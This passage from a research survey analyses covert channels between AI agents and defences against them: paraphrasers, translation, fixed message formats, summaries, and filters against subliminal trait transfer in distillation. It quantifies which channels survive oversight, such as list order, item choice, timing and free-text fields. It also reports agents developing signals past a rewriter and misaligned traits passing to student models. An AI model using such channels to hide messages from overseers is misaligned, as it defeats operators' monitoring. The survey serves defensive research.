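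A capable paraphraser is therefore a strong defense against long payloads, such as passwords or detailed instructions, when the covert channel depends on token choice. Sentence-level marks are more worrying, because a single bit can survive even a strict paraphrase. If the presence or absence of a SAMark watermark encoded one covert bit, the rates in the table would give a residual capacity of about 0.7 bits per text of roughly a kilobyte, compared with about 0.2 bits for KGW. Both are below the 3 bits per kilobyte from 2023, but repeating the same mark across several texts would make the signal more reliable.

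Agents also usually lack the control that watermarking requires. KGW changes the model's next-token scores during generation, which an agent can't normally do to itself. SAMark samples about 47 tokens for every token it delivers, because it writes up to 64 candidates for each sentence and keeps one. An agent with software tools might be able to imitate this, but an operator could notice the extra computation.

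Huo and colleagues suggest that dividing the map of meanings into more regions could let each sentence carry several bits, but leave this for future work. AliMark uses eight bits per sentence, but its detector already has the whole sequence and only checks whether the text matches it, so these bits aren't a payload in the same sense. It is therefore still unknown how much new information a sentence-level code could deliver through a current paraphraser, and a warden shouldn't assume the amount is small just because token-level payloads did poorly.

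### Translation as re-encoding

Translation replaces nearly every word, so it should remove any watermark that depends on particular tokens. He, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* with KGW and two other schemes. Two seven-billion-parameter models wrote 200-token answers to 500 English prompts, and GPT-3.5 translated the answers into Chinese, Japanese, French and German.

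Translation left little of the watermarks. Their strength afterwards differed from the original by 84% to 98% on average, depending on the scheme and model. Texts with a stronger mark before translation were only slightly more likely to have a stronger one afterwards. The marks survived no better in French and German, which share many words and structures with English, than in Chinese and Japanese.

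Translating a text into another language and back is less effective. According to He and colleagues, both this *back-translation* and paraphrasing tend to keep some of the original word sequences. For example, a model that translates "the backup finished" into German and back may well produce "finished" again. He and colleagues removed more of the watermark by having the model answer in Chinese and translating the answer into English. For the three schemes, the chance that a detector scored a marked text above an unmarked one then fell to between 54% and 67%.

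The newer results in the table support the same conclusion. After back-translation through Chinese, the KGW detector still recognized 54% of the book summaries and 64% of the web texts. The older sentence-level schemes survived back-translation better than either kind of paraphrase, probably because translators usually keep sentences in order, while paraphrasers may merge and move them. A warden that relied on back-translation alone would leave most of these marks in place.

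A warden could instead deliver the translation itself. Most current models read many languages, so the receiving agent could often work from a German or Chinese version. Names, code and quotations would still pass through unchanged. Operators who want to read the traffic would need to know the language or trust another translation.

Translation did little measurable harm to the answers that He and colleagues examined. In news summarization, for example, back-translation lowered the quality score for KGW text from 14.2 to 14.1. That score counts the words a summary shares with a reference, so it is a poor test of whether a particular time or number was preserved.

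A sender can also tie its signal to concepts instead of words. X-SIR, a watermark built by He and colleagues, uses a bilingual dictionary to put each word and its translations in the same part of the vocabulary. If "backup" is green, so are its Chinese and Japanese equivalents. This raised detection rates by about 45 percentage points on average in tests with those two languages. The gain was smaller for French and German, which the model's vocabulary covered less well. One-way translation therefore defends well against codes that depend on the words of one language, but not against every code in the wording.

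### Why enough small changes erase any watermark

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that every watermark is removable without loss of quality if two assumptions hold:

- **A way to check quality.** Whoever removes the mark can tell whether a changed text is still at least as good an answer to the prompt as the original.
- **A source of random changes.** A reasonable share of these changes preserve quality, and enough of them in a row can lead from any good answer to any other.

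The remover makes many small random changes to the marked text, one at a time, and keeps each change only if the text's quality is still high enough.

This works like shuffling a deck of cards. After enough rounds, the order of the cards no longer depends on how the deck started. In the same way, the final text no longer depends on the marked one, or on the secret key behind the mark. The detector is then no more likely to flag it than any other text produced without the key. In the simplest case, in which every change preserves quality, the chance of success is at least

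$$(1-\varepsilon_{\text{pos}})(1-\varepsilon_{\text{dist}})$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{pos}}$ is the detector's false-alarm rate and $\varepsilon_{\text{dist}}$ measures how far the text still is from fully shuffled. More rounds bring $\varepsilon_{\text{dist}}$ close to zero. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the remover therefore succeeds about 99% of the time. If some changes reduce quality, it needs more attempts but can get just as far.

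Zhang and colleagues tried the method on 200-token news texts generated by Llama-2-7B. A weaker model replaced short passages, and other models checked the quality. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for KGW, and from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7 for two other schemes. GPT-4 rated the results only slightly worse than the originals, but it strongly preferred Llama's text to anything the weaker model wrote by itself, so the quality check was essential. These results support Roger and Greenblatt's proposal to use a weak but trusted paraphraser.

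Even so, some of the watermark remained. Unmarked text has an average z-score of zero, so four texts that each scored 1.6 would have a combined score of about 3.3. The researchers had stopped once the average text no longer looked suspicious by the usual standard, and they expected further rounds to remove more of the watermark.

The proof doesn't conflict with SAMark's high survival rates, because Huo and colleagues rewrote each text once, apart from the round trip through Chinese. *SemTrace* (2026) cites earlier evidence that repeated paraphrasing can greatly weaken watermark detectors. A warden that used many rounds would spend more time and computing on every message, since one model must make each small change and another must check it.

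Zhang and colleagues also offer a thought experiment in which the user adds an arbitrary numerical test to the prompt, chosen so that on average only one good answer passes it. A model that passes the test has no freedom left to choose between answers, so it can't hide a watermark in its choice. Models in 2023 couldn't compute even simple tests of this kind. An agent with a code tool now can, but it would have to find the right answer by trial and error. Removing 30 bits of freedom would take about a billion drafts.

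### What a warden has to preserve

The proof seems to work in the warden's favor, because the warden needs neither the secret key nor any knowledge of the scheme. It also extends beyond watermarks. If the final text doesn't depend on the sender's text at all, any covert channel has zero residual capacity.

Unfortunately, the same is true of the sender's actual message. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that their method doesn't preserve meaning. If the prompt asks for an essay, the remover only needs to produce another essay that would get the same grade. Applied to the backup report from the first section, the method could produce an equally well-written report in which the backup finished at 03:15 and no files failed.

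A warden could reject every change that alters the facts, but then it may no longer meet the two assumptions. Checking whether two texts mean the same thing to the receiving agent is harder than checking whether a text reads well. Even if each accepted change has only a 1% chance of altering a detail unnoticed, only about 37% of messages will come through 100 changes intact. Comparing each version with the original would catch some gradual drift, but not a difference the checker fails to recognize.

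The random changes may also fail to alter some parts of a text. Renaming a variable in a program, for example, requires changing every occurrence at once. If the warden changes one occurrence at a time, the first change breaks the program and the quality check rejects it, so the old name stays, along with any information in it. Prose tolerates single changes better, but a report with many exact figures and cross-references can have similar problems.

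Zhang and colleagues discuss prompts that allow only one good answer, such as a set of equations with a prescribed format for the solution. Any change to that answer lowers its quality, but they reply that this also rules out adding a watermark. Their reply works because the watermark and its remover are limited to the same good answers. A sender, however, has options that a warden doesn't. The agent that wrote the backup report, for example, could choose the hour of the retry, but the warden has to deliver that hour unchanged.

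*SemTrace* puts a watermark in choices of this kind. Each bit selects one of two factual alternatives based on a source document, and the detector checks which one a later text implies. Rewording the statement leaves the bit intact, so a paraphraser can remove it only by omitting the fact or replacing it with another.

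## Information carried by meaning, and messages limited to fixed formats

A paraphraser is meant to preserve a message's meaning, so it also preserves any payload the sender has encoded in the choice of what to say. Motwani and colleagues proved that if a paraphraser removes every trace of the original wording, the channel can carry at most the semantic entropy of the message, which is the uncertainty about its meaning.

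### Why semantic entropy is the limit

In the proof, the model first picks a fact to state and then picks words for it. An *ideal paraphraser* discards those words and draws new ones for the same fact.

Suppose the agent from the backup example decides to retry the failed files at noon. It could write "at noon", "at midday" or "at 12:00". The ideal paraphraser picks its own version at random, with the same probabilities whichever one the agent wrote. The receiver still learns that the retry is at noon, but learns nothing about the agent's wording. The payload therefore influences the delivered text only through the fact:

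payload → fact → original wording → delivered wording

A step in this chain can lose information about the payload but can't add any. The delivered text therefore contains no more information about the payload than the fact does, and that amount can't exceed the entropy of the fact:

$$I(\text{payload};\text{delivered text}) \le I(\text{payload};\text{fact}) \le H(\text{fact})$$

As before, $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy.

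Motwani and colleagues doubt that a sender could reach this limit in practice, partly because a receiver can't always work out the fact from the words. "She has wings," for example, may describe a bird or be a metaphor. Practical codes also waste some of the available capacity.

Semantic entropy limits how much hidden information a sender can get past a perfect paraphraser. Real paraphrasers keep some of the original wording, as the surviving synonym payloads in the StegoGuard-LM test show, so a sender can get more than that past them.

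### A sender that changes its habits

The limit that Motwani and colleagues give also depends on how the sender behaves. It is the entropy of the facts that the model would normally choose, but a sender with a payload may choose differently. The channel's capacity, which covers every way of using it, may therefore be higher than this limit.

Suppose an agent normally schedules retries at noon 93% of the time and at each of seven other hours 1% of the time. The semantic entropy of that choice is about 0.56 bits. If the agent instead uses all eight hours equally often to send a message, it transmits 3 bits per report, more than five times the supposed limit. When the agent can change its habits, the limit is the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts the receiver can tell apart, which here is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

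The lower limit still holds for a sender that has to look normal. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin (2007) analyzed schemes in which messages with a payload have exactly the same probability distribution as ordinary ones, so no statistical test can reliably detect the payload. A sender that meets this condition has to choose noon 93% of the time and can't exceed 0.56 bits.

A warden can catch a sender that breaks this condition only if the warden knows how often a normal sender would choose each option. A warden could realistically know this for a nightly backup report, but nobody knows it for an agent working on a new problem. An operator running such an agent should assume the higher ceiling.

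### Counting the choices

When eight options are equally good and the sender normally picks each equally often, both limits are 3 bits, which is also the figure in the first section for the hour of the retry.

The order of a list can also carry hidden information. Five items have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, which can encode log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. Ten items can encode about 21.8 bits. A paraphraser may well keep the order because it might matter. When the order doesn't matter, as in a list of five files that failed, the warden can sort the list alphabetically and remove all 6.9 bits without losing any meaning.

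Sorting a list of instructions can put the steps in an order that doesn't work. If one of five steps has to come before another, only half of the possible orders are valid, but the choice among them can still carry 5.9 bits. A warden that knows this rule can remove the channel by always delivering the alphabetically first valid order. But Motwani and colleagues point out that the right order may depend on events the warden can't observe. For example, an agent may have moved the database check to the top because of an alarm or to encode hidden information, and the message looks the same either way.

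Sorting also doesn't affect which items the sender includes. An agent that mentions three of eight equally relevant files can choose them in 56 ways, so its choice can carry 5.8 bits. Roger and Greenblatt had already identified examples and program code as hard to paraphrase, and such choices are a further difficulty.

Experiments confirm that information in these choices survives rewording. *Conceptual Steganography* reports that signals in how a model reasons survived ordinary paraphrasing better than signals in its keywords, and that even telling the paraphraser which habit to remove did not close the channel. In *Hand and Brain*, Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues measured 2.13 bits per decision about how to proceed on math problems, and reduced this to 0.08 by having a small trusted model write the start of each step.

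An operator can also make a choice for the sender in advance, which avoids the false reports caused by changing it in transit. If the operator's scheduler picks the hour and tells the sender before it writes, the hour carries no payload and both agents have the same plan. But the operator has to know beforehand which choices will come up, and needs a trusted program or model that can make them well.

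### Hiding as a game

An ideal paraphraser may change all of the wording and none of the meaning. Moulin and O'Sullivan (2003), in *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding*, developed a more general theory in which the warden may change anything, but only up to a limit. The sender slightly alters an ordinary message to add a payload, and the warden then alters the result to destroy the payload. Each has a *distortion* limit on how far the new version may differ from the old one. The *hiding capacity* is the rate the sender can guarantee when both sides play as well as possible.

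In a simple case, the message is a string of random bits, distortion is the share of bits changed, and the receiver has the original for comparison. The table gives the hiding capacity for a sender that may change 10% of the bits.

| Share of bits the warden may change | Hiding capacity per bit of the message |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 bits |
| 10% | 0.21 bits |
| 25% | 0.07 bits |
| 50% | 0 |

A warden allowed to change as much of the message as the sender did removes a little over half of the capacity. The warden can remove all of the capacity only if it is allowed to replace the message with random bits.

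In November 2026, Huo and Xiang (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, extended the game to messages that have both a form and a meaning. As in the proof by Motwani and colleagues, the sender chooses a meaning and a fixed random procedure picks the form. The receiver decodes the payload from the meaning of what arrives. Both the sender and the warden now have two limits, one for changes of form and one for changes of meaning. The capacity is

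$$C = \max_Q \min_A \left[\, I(U;Y \mid K) - I(U;S \mid K) \,\right]$$

where $Q$ is the sender's strategy and $A$ is the warden's. $S$ is the meaning of the original message, $U$ is the code that carries the payload, $Y$ is the meaning that arrives, and $K$ is information that the sender and receiver share but the warden lacks, such as a secret key. The first term is how much the receiver learns about the code. The second is how far the sender had to fit the code to the original message, which leaves less room for the payload. The sender picks the strategy that gives the highest value after the warden has responded as harmfully as it can.

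A paraphraser's effect on a covert channel depends decisively on how much it may change the meaning. In an example from Huo and Xiang, every bit has its own meaning, and a warden that may change half of the bits reduces the capacity to zero. If the warden may not change any meaning, it has to deliver the message unchanged, and a sender that may change 10% of the bits has its full capacity of 0.47 bits.

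Hiding information in meaning is not always better for a sender than hiding it in form. Huo and Xiang proved that it can't be better when the warden has the same powers and success is measured the same way in both cases, because a sender that controls only the meaning has fewer options than one that also controls the exact form. In an approximate calculation with three symbols, two of which had the same meaning, capacity fell from 0.298 bits per symbol to between 0.187 and 0.266. Meaning becomes the better place to hide information when the warden can rewrite the form freely but must preserve the meaning, as operators ask a paraphraser to do.

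The theory is hard to apply to agents for two reasons. The first is that its formula lets the warden respond to the sender's code, while an operator usually installs a paraphraser first and leaves it in place while the agents work. Huo and Xiang show that the sender does at least as well when the warden has to commit first, so the formula may understate how much information gets past a fixed paraphraser. The agents in *Despite Instructions* had this advantage because they developed their signal with a permanent rewriter already in place.

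The second is that the theory limits average distortion. Slight changes to 1% of an image's pixels may be acceptable wherever they are, but changing 1% of the facts in a report may be harmless or disastrous, depending on which facts they are.

### Limiting what a message can say

If a warden can't safely change the meaning of a message, the operator can restrict the meanings available to the agents. A message with three fields that allow 4, 8 and 16 values has 4 × 8 × 16 = 512 possible versions, so it carries at most 9 bits. This limit holds whatever code the agents use, however capable the sender is, and whatever the sender normally does. By comparison, the first section's generous limit for 1,000 characters of English prose was about 2,400 bits.

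The 9 bits include the honest content of the message. In the backup record, a time given to the minute has 1,440 possible values, so it carries 10.5 bits. A count of failed files from 0 to 255 carries 8 bits and the hour of the retry carries 4.6, for a total of about 23. If the operator's software copies the time and the count from the backup log, the agent controls only the 4.6 bits of the retry. Limiting retries to eight possible hours of the day reduces this to 3 bits.

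These ceilings apply only if the warden reads the values and writes them into a new record in one standard form. Agents often exchange records in JSON, a text format that allows fields in any order and extra spaces between them. Three fields have six possible orders, which would add 2.6 bits if the warden delivered the original record. If a field is optional, leaving it out counts as another value.

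The operator also has to control when and how often the agents send messages. A sender that can send a message in any minute of an hour gains up to 5.9 bits from the timing alone, unless the warden delivers messages on a fixed schedule. 100 messages capped at 9 bits each can carry up to 900 bits in total.

### Formats designed against prompt injection

Developers already limit agents' messages in this way to defend against *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes one such defense, the *dual-LLM pattern*. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text and sends answers to a privileged model, which has tools but never reads the text itself. The answers have to meet fixed safety constraints.

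In one application, a model reads files and reports only whether each is an invoice. A malicious file can at most cause the model to label it as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by submitting a real one. Limiting the output to this label is therefore a good defense against prompt injection. However, the labels can still serve as a covert channel that carries one bit per file, so 100 files could carry 100 bits.

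In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model report whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. None of these can contain an instruction in words, but a sender and receiver that share a code can still use them to pass messages. For example, a 64-bit whole number can hold eight characters of text.

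They built three agents with this design. The last column of the table gives a calculation of how much information the quarantined model could convey through the fields they chose.

| Agent | What the quarantined model reports | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 6.9 bits per review |
| Calendar | a list of hours that suit the other person, out of 63 in the week | 63 bits, if the list is sorted and may have any length |
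| Bug fixing | the type of bug, the size of the repair, and the file, lines and role of each suspicious passage | about 29 bits per passage for the file and lines, in a project with 1,000 files of 1,000 lines |

The shopping agent bases its decision on the median of each score, which would also help against covert channels. If a program computes the medians and passes on nothing else, the reviews can carry at most about 8.8 bits per product, however many there are. Ten reviews passed on separately could carry 69 bits.

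In the bug-fixing agent, a planner that has not read the bug report writes three repair plans. A quarantined judge that has read the report picks the best plan and returns only its number instead of an explanation. That number carries at most 1.6 bits. The privileged agent still gets a detailed plan in ordinary language, but the judge can influence that plan only by choosing among the three. This works when the receiving side can produce good proposals by itself.

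The calendar agent, by contrast, leaves room for covert messages. Its quarantined model also writes a description of the meeting, which goes into the calendar without the privileged agent reading it. This protects the privileged agent from injected instructions, but any other agent that later reads the calendar receives free text.

Other designs have similar gaps. *SPA* (2026) requires the quarantined model to return exactly one record that matches a fixed schema, with no comments or additional fields. The schema determines how much information the record can carry, and a single free-text field can restore every channel that exists in prose. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) proposes checking messages between agents against schemas, but suggests that agents arranging a meeting might still describe its context in their own words.

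A fixed vocabulary also doesn't limit how often an agent uses it. In a banking test in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), a list of permitted payees blocked payments to unlisted recipients but not a second payment to a listed company. Two cooperating agents could use such repetitions to pass information.

Some systems tag secret values to stop an agent from sending them, but this can also miss leaks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a program that sends 1 if a secret answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Neither number is copied from the secret, so neither has a tag, but the choice of number reveals the answer. A limit on the number of possible messages is more dependable because it includes this bit regardless of where it came from.

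### What fixed formats cost

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, measured how well agents work when one side's messages arrive only as structured records. In their main tests, a user's assistant planned a trip by talking to a travel company's agent. Each message from the company went through three steps:

1. A model converted it into a record with predefined fields, such as the price per night.
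2. A program checked every value against the permitted list or type and removed anything else.
3. Another step replaced names with labels such as "hotel_3", so that not even a name could carry text to the assistant.

A model had worked out the permitted fields from harmless sample conversations. The number of fields ranged from 112 to 217, depending on the subject. A second filter made the user's personal data less specific before the assistant saw it.

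The table shows what share of the task's required parts each assistant covered while the company's agent tried to extract private information.

| Model | Without the filters | With both filters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.1% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 96.6% | 95.6% |

Two models did better with the filters and two did worse, and the largest loss was about four percentage points. With the converter alone, GPT-5 covered 95.6%, and the rating of its plans rose from 8.07 to 8.55. The assistants evidently got most of what they needed to plan a trip from structured messages.

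These figures probably understate how much the restriction would reduce the performance of cooperating agents. Abdelnabi and colleagues think the assistants improved partly because the converter removed attempts to manipulate them. Agents that work for the same operator normally don't manipulate each other, so they would benefit less from the converter. Travel planning also suits fixed fields, since most of the content is dates, prices and categories. The researchers say such a restriction is not possible for general-purpose applications, such as a search engine that has to read web pages.

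They also didn't test how well the format blocks covert channels, and their results for the two kinds of filter don't show this. If a sender could freely include or omit each of 112 fields, those choices alone could carry up to 112 bits per message. The converter only handles messages to the assistant, so an operator worried about covert channels would need a second one for the replies.

The program that validates the fields checks that each value is permitted, but not that it is true. The converter, like a paraphraser, should therefore be a weak, trusted model, because a copy of the sender could pass on a payload through its choice of valid values. Even if the converter were such a copy, the format would still limit how much information each message could carry.

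There is less evidence on tasks that need more judgment. Jacob and colleagues call the performance of their restricted agents "strong, non-trivial", and none of their attacks succeeded against these agents, as the design guarantees. But a bug report reduced to categories and line numbers leaves out the user's account of what went wrong, so the privileged agent has to reconstruct it from the code. Explaining a new idea to another agent would be even harder, because nobody can define the fields for a new idea in advance.

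### Summaries

Where fixed fields are too restrictive, an operator can have a trusted model summarize each message. Theory supports shortening messages as a defense. *Information theoretic analysis of steganography* (O'Sullivan, Moulin and Ettinger, 1998) showed that the warden's best strategy in the hiding game corresponds to optimal data compression. A warden using this strategy reduces the message to the coarsest description that is still accurate enough, then delivers a message based only on that description.

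Rounding is the simplest example. Giving the time of the backup to the nearest hour instead of the nearest minute reduces the most information it can carry from 10.5 bits to 4.6. The second filter that Abdelnabi and colleagues tested similarly made personal data less precise, turning a home address into "the Paris area" and an exact age into "adult". With that filter alone, GPT-5 covered 98.8% of the task, compared with 96.6% without it, so the lost precision did not visibly hurt its performance.

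A prose summary is less predictable than a rounded number. Like a context-aware paraphraser, it should drop side remarks, but it will keep any decision the receiver needs to know, along with any payload hidden in that decision. The summarizer's wording can also reflect the original, as a paraphraser's can.

Limiting a summary's length caps the information it can carry. At roughly 2.4 bits per character, a 100-character summary can carry at most about 240 bits, a tenth of the limit for 1,000 characters. That is still far more than the 9 bits in the three-field message, and a shorter summary is more likely to omit something the receiver needs. An operator can usually say how precise a time or a price needs to be, but which details matter in an explanation of why a program failed may only become clear when the receiver tries to fix it.

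## Traits passed from one model to another through training data

Training on text from one model can change another model even when nobody has hidden anything in the text. This can happen in *distillation*, a common way to build cheaper models by training a *student* model on the output of a *teacher* model. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up traits of its teacher that are unrelated to the text it trains on. They called this *subliminal learning*.

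### Owls in lists of numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment in four steps:

1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves some animal, and the teacher then continues short lists of random numbers.
2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. The student trains on the remaining answers without ever seeing the teacher's prompt.
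4. The researchers ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

Cloud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 models. Their student models named the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favorite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). They also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or worked through math problems step by step. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the result with numbers for the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

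In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained five open models on step-by-step math solutions written by teacher models that each had a favorite animal. Before training, they removed wrong answers and any mention of the animal. The probability that a student would name its teacher's favorite animal rose by only 3.3 percentage points on average, but the change varied widely. In Gemma 3 with four billion parameters, the probability rose from 3% to 57% for wolves and stayed close to zero for pandas.

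### What the filters missed

Cloud and colleagues also tested a misaligned teacher, one that gave malicious answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from its lists. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that students trained on the remaining numbers still gave unethical and dangerous answers more often. The article also quotes Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who suspects that the filters missed some meaningful references to the trait. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not tell which ones came from a teacher with the trait.

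A later experiment supports Cloud's side. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to a model's parameters and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened it if the trait traveled through meaningful associations, such as one between cats and the number nine. Accidental connections inside the model therefore seem to carry much of the trait, and a filter that looks for meaning would not detect them.

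*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that student agents acquired a preference for an unsafe action from records of safe tasks, even after strict keyword filtering.

### Why imitation carries unrelated traits

Cloud and colleagues supported their experiments with a theorem about *gradient steps*, the small adjustments to a model's parameters that make up its training. Suppose teacher and student start with identical parameters, and training then changes the teacher's by a small amount $\Delta$. Its answers to some unrelated prompts change by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output depends on each parameter. If the student takes one small step toward those answers, and training penalizes squared differences, its own parameters change by

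$$\delta = \eta J^{T}J\Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The second expression measures how far the student moves in the teacher's direction. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the teacher's answers to those prompts have changed at all.

In a toy model with only two parameters, $a$ and $b$, the numbers the model writes depend on $a + b$, and its preference for owls depends on $a$ alone. Training has raised the teacher's $a$ by 1, so its numbers have shifted by 1. The student is trained only on those numbers. Since $a$ and $b$ affect them equally, a step of size 0.1 raises both parameters by 0.1, which slightly increases the student's preference for owls. In a different model, the numbers might not depend on the owl parameter, and training on them would then leave the preference unchanged.

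The theorem covers only the first training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that it does not guarantee that later steps continue in the same direction, especially once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, but the owl-loving teacher had only been given a prompt.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that when a prompt gives the teacher its trait, the prompt acts much like a *steering vector*, a fixed shift in the model's internal activity, and the student learns a similar shift. Removing the shift while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the learned shift in the trained student removed more than half of the trait.

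### Does the student need the same base model?

Both explanations suggest that transfer works best between copies of the same model, which is mainly where Cloud and colleagues found it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested which shared properties matter. They used two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, whose versions differ in known ways, and compared students of teachers biased toward an animal with control students. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name the animal, and the median gain among those students.

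| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting parameters and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
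| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these shares are far above chance, so transfer can occur without a shared base model, but a shared base makes it much stronger and more reliable. Some of the cross-model results for Pythia required training the student for so long that its general language ability declined. Choosing a teacher from another model family therefore reduces the risk of transfer but does not eliminate it.

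### Shuffling and redrawing the numbers

The simplest way to rewrite a list of numbers is to reorder it. Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all the teacher's answers, which kept the full set of numbers but destroyed their order and their connection to the prompts. According to Tang and colleagues, this sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found the same in Qwen and Gemma. Both groups concluded that the trait depends on how the numbers follow one another.

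Tang and colleagues got a different result from a similar test. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's answers. Then they took answers from an unbiased model and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. The new lists kept none of the teacher's sequences, yet they preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

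The results probably differ because models differ in where they put the signal. Tang and colleagues used small models without instruction training, while the earlier tests used larger models with it. An operator who doesn't know which case applies would have to remove both the order and the frequencies. This is easy with meaningless numbers but would ruin data in which the numbers have meaning.

### Paraphrasing the prompt

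Studies of paraphrasing seem to contradict each other partly because they rewrote different parts of the data. Each training example consists of a prompt and an answer. Schrodi and colleagues paraphrased the prompt, so the student saw different wording from the prompt the teacher had answered. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that*, summarize the result as reduced transfer, while Hadley and Gultepe describe the signal as destroyed.

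Yanagisawa and colleagues also paraphrased only the prompts, replacing the instructions around each math problem with one of 5,184 equivalent versions written by GPT-5. The student still acquired the trait in many of their combinations of model and animal.

The mechanism Schrodi and colleagues describe may explain why prompts matter at all. They traced most of the signal to a small share of *divergence tokens*, which occur where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. A new prompt can change the student's predictions at those places, and so what it learns from them. But long math solutions contain many such places, and the solutions themselves stayed the same, so neither test shows what happens when a warden rewrites the teacher's own words.

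### Paraphrasing the answers

Paraphrasing can itself pass on a trait when the biased model does the paraphrasing. Gisler and colleagues prompted a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal and told it to faithfully reword 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. Another model scored how well each paraphrase preserved the meaning, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1.

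Students trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral paraphraser, and eagles 11.1 points more often. The effect was two to three points for wolves and elephants, and inconclusive for owls. It was about as strong when the sentences insulted the animal. When a model that loved dolphins faithfully paraphrased attacks on them, students trained on the paraphrases chose dolphins 18.1 points more often. Since the paraphraser didn't choose what the sentences meant, its influence must have come almost entirely from wording.

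This matters when an operator paraphrases agents' messages and later trains a model on the logs, because the paraphraser then acts as a teacher for that model. Checking that the paraphraser preserves meaning isn't enough to show that it is harmless, so Roger and Greenblatt's requirement of a trusted paraphraser applies here too. It would probably help to use a paraphraser from a different model family than the future student.

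Rewording by a different model should remove most of a signal that only copies of the teacher can pick up, but it is less effective for ordinary prose. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on a teacher's short prose answers. The trained models named the teacher's favorite subject 58% of the time on average, and still did so 36% of the time when another model had reworded every answer before training. Prose gives a teacher more ways to express a preference than numbers do. Some of these, such as tone or the choice of details, may mean the same thing to every model, and a faithful paraphraser will tend to keep them.

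### Defenses that change the training

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token, so there is no teacher-written text to paraphrase. Tang and colleagues found that preferences also passed through these probabilities in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Excluding animal names from the calculation greatly reduced the transfer but did not always eliminate it.

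A developer can instead limit how the student learns. Yanagisawa and colleagues penalized the student for departing from its original predictions early in training, then gradually lifted the penalty. With math solutions, this cut the average transfer from 3.3 to 0.9 points and reduced the gain in math accuracy only from 23.0 to 22.2 points. The method reduced transfer more consistently than paraphrasing the prompts did, but it did not remove the strongest traits. Gemma's probability of naming wolves fell from 57% to 23%, still far above the original 3%.

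Another method, *inoculation prompting*, adds the prompt that gave the teacher its trait to the student's training examples. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) lists it among existing preventive methods. Developers can use this method only if they know that prompt, which they don't when the trait is unknown.

### Measuring a trait instead of a payload

Bits are a poor measure of subliminal learning because it differs from messages between running agents. Nobody chooses a payload, so a receiver has nothing to recover exactly. The student model acquires traits through changes to its parameters during training, not by decoding a message. Small tendencies spread over thousands of examples add up, much as a faint watermark becomes detectable over many texts.

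If a teacher model prefers one of five animals, identifying that animal takes at most 2.3 bits. Ten thousand answers of ten three-digit numbers each take up roughly 500 kilobytes, so the rate is about 0.005 bits per kilobyte. That is hundreds of times lower than the 3 bits per kilobyte that Roger and Greenblatt considered mostly useless for hidden reasoning. But the student model keeps the preference in every later conversation, and the trait could be misalignment instead of a preference for owls.

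A better measure of a rewriting defense is the share of the trait that remains:

$$R = \frac{t_{\text{rewritten}} - t_{\text{control}}}{t_{\text{original}} - t_{\text{control}}}$$

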